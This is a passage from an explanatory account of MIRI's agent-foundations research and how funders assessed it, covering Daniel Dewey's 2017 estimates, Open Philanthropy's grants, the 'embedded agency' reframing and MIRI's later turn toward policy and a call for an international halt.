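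That reply is plausible when a system's designers have an ideal in mind. It is weaker for a system trained to succeed at many tasks, because its rules of thumb may not approximate any particular ideal.

Soares thought his real disagreement with the advisers was about two other things. He was more pessimistic than they were about making a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first, perhaps in a shift as large as the one from hand-written expert systems to deep learning. These views help explain why evidence that AI was moving towards neural networks did not persuade him to drop the work. He wanted theory that might change that direction, but a small non-profit had little chance of doing so while companies were investing heavily in methods that already worked.

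MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence about its progress. But the reviewers described the papers' aims accurately and praised Fallenstein and Kumar's work, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all of their doubts.

Soares had a better defence of the two papers on logical uncertainty. One gave a method that respected logical relations, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learned patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. Neither was very interesting alone, and the simplest versions of the two methods conflicted. Working out how to combine them led to logical induction, which reviewers could not read about because MIRI had not yet written it up.

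### Dewey's estimate and the later grants

In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of the research on reliable agents. He thought the best case for it was that people who don't understand how an AI should reason will make many design mistakes, and that even a small one could be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory, but put the chance that this kind of work would apply to early advanced AI at about 25 per cent.

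His main evidence was that he could find no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning, such as AIXI or Solomonoff induction, had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was much weaker support than MIRI's argument needed. Soares answered that AIXI added little to ideas the field already used, and that probability theory and the work of Shannon and Turing were fairer examples of useful theory.

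Dewey was also about 75 per cent confident that other research looked more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He argued that an AI trained like this would not need a perfect understanding of people to see that they would object to being killed. He expected some early systems to fail in ways that would show researchers whether they needed more theory, but he admitted that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems.

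Dewey gave mature work on reliable agents about a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. Karnofsky's two figures from 2012 had implied less than 1 per cent on a roughly similar question. Dewey thought 10 per cent was enough to justify continuing the research at about its current size, since few others would fund it. He also thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up.

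Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but corrected its account of tiny errors leading to disaster. He did not expect an AGI to need bug-free code. He worried more about early choices that look minor but are hard to undo, like the C programming language's way of marking the end of a piece of text, which has caused security holes for decades. He thought a project with a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that did not work.

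Open Philanthropy (2017) increased its support, recommending $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had turned down in 2016. It did so partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively, and partly because it had made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It remained sceptical of the research overall, but now saw a better case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records a further $7.7 million, although the funder's view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. The size of these grants is therefore a poor measure of how far the funder agreed with the agenda.

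### How MIRI's own position changed

MIRI had also already begun to work on machine learning. Taylor et al. (2016) described eight areas of research on making advanced learning systems safe, many of which other machine learning researchers were already studying. This agenda dealt more directly with the objection that future AI would probably learn from data. Open Philanthropy welcomed the change but was unsure whether MIRI had any advantage in a field where it had little practical experience.

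In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant presented much of the older work again under the name "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. They said they studied these problems because they were confused about how such an agent could reason well, and had not chosen them by imagining a disaster that each would cause. The same year, Soares called MIRI's aim "deconfusion" and announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private, which made it even harder for outsiders to judge whether the work was relevant. By the end of 2020 MIRI was reporting limited progress on its newer projects and reconsidering its strategy.

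In January 2024 MIRI put influencing policy and public opinion ahead of technical research, because it thought safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the development of more capable systems. Researchers from its agent foundations group, including Demski, left later that year and continued the work elsewhere. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. They still think people should understand a superintelligent machine before building one, but no longer expect MIRI or anyone else to manage this in time without a halt.
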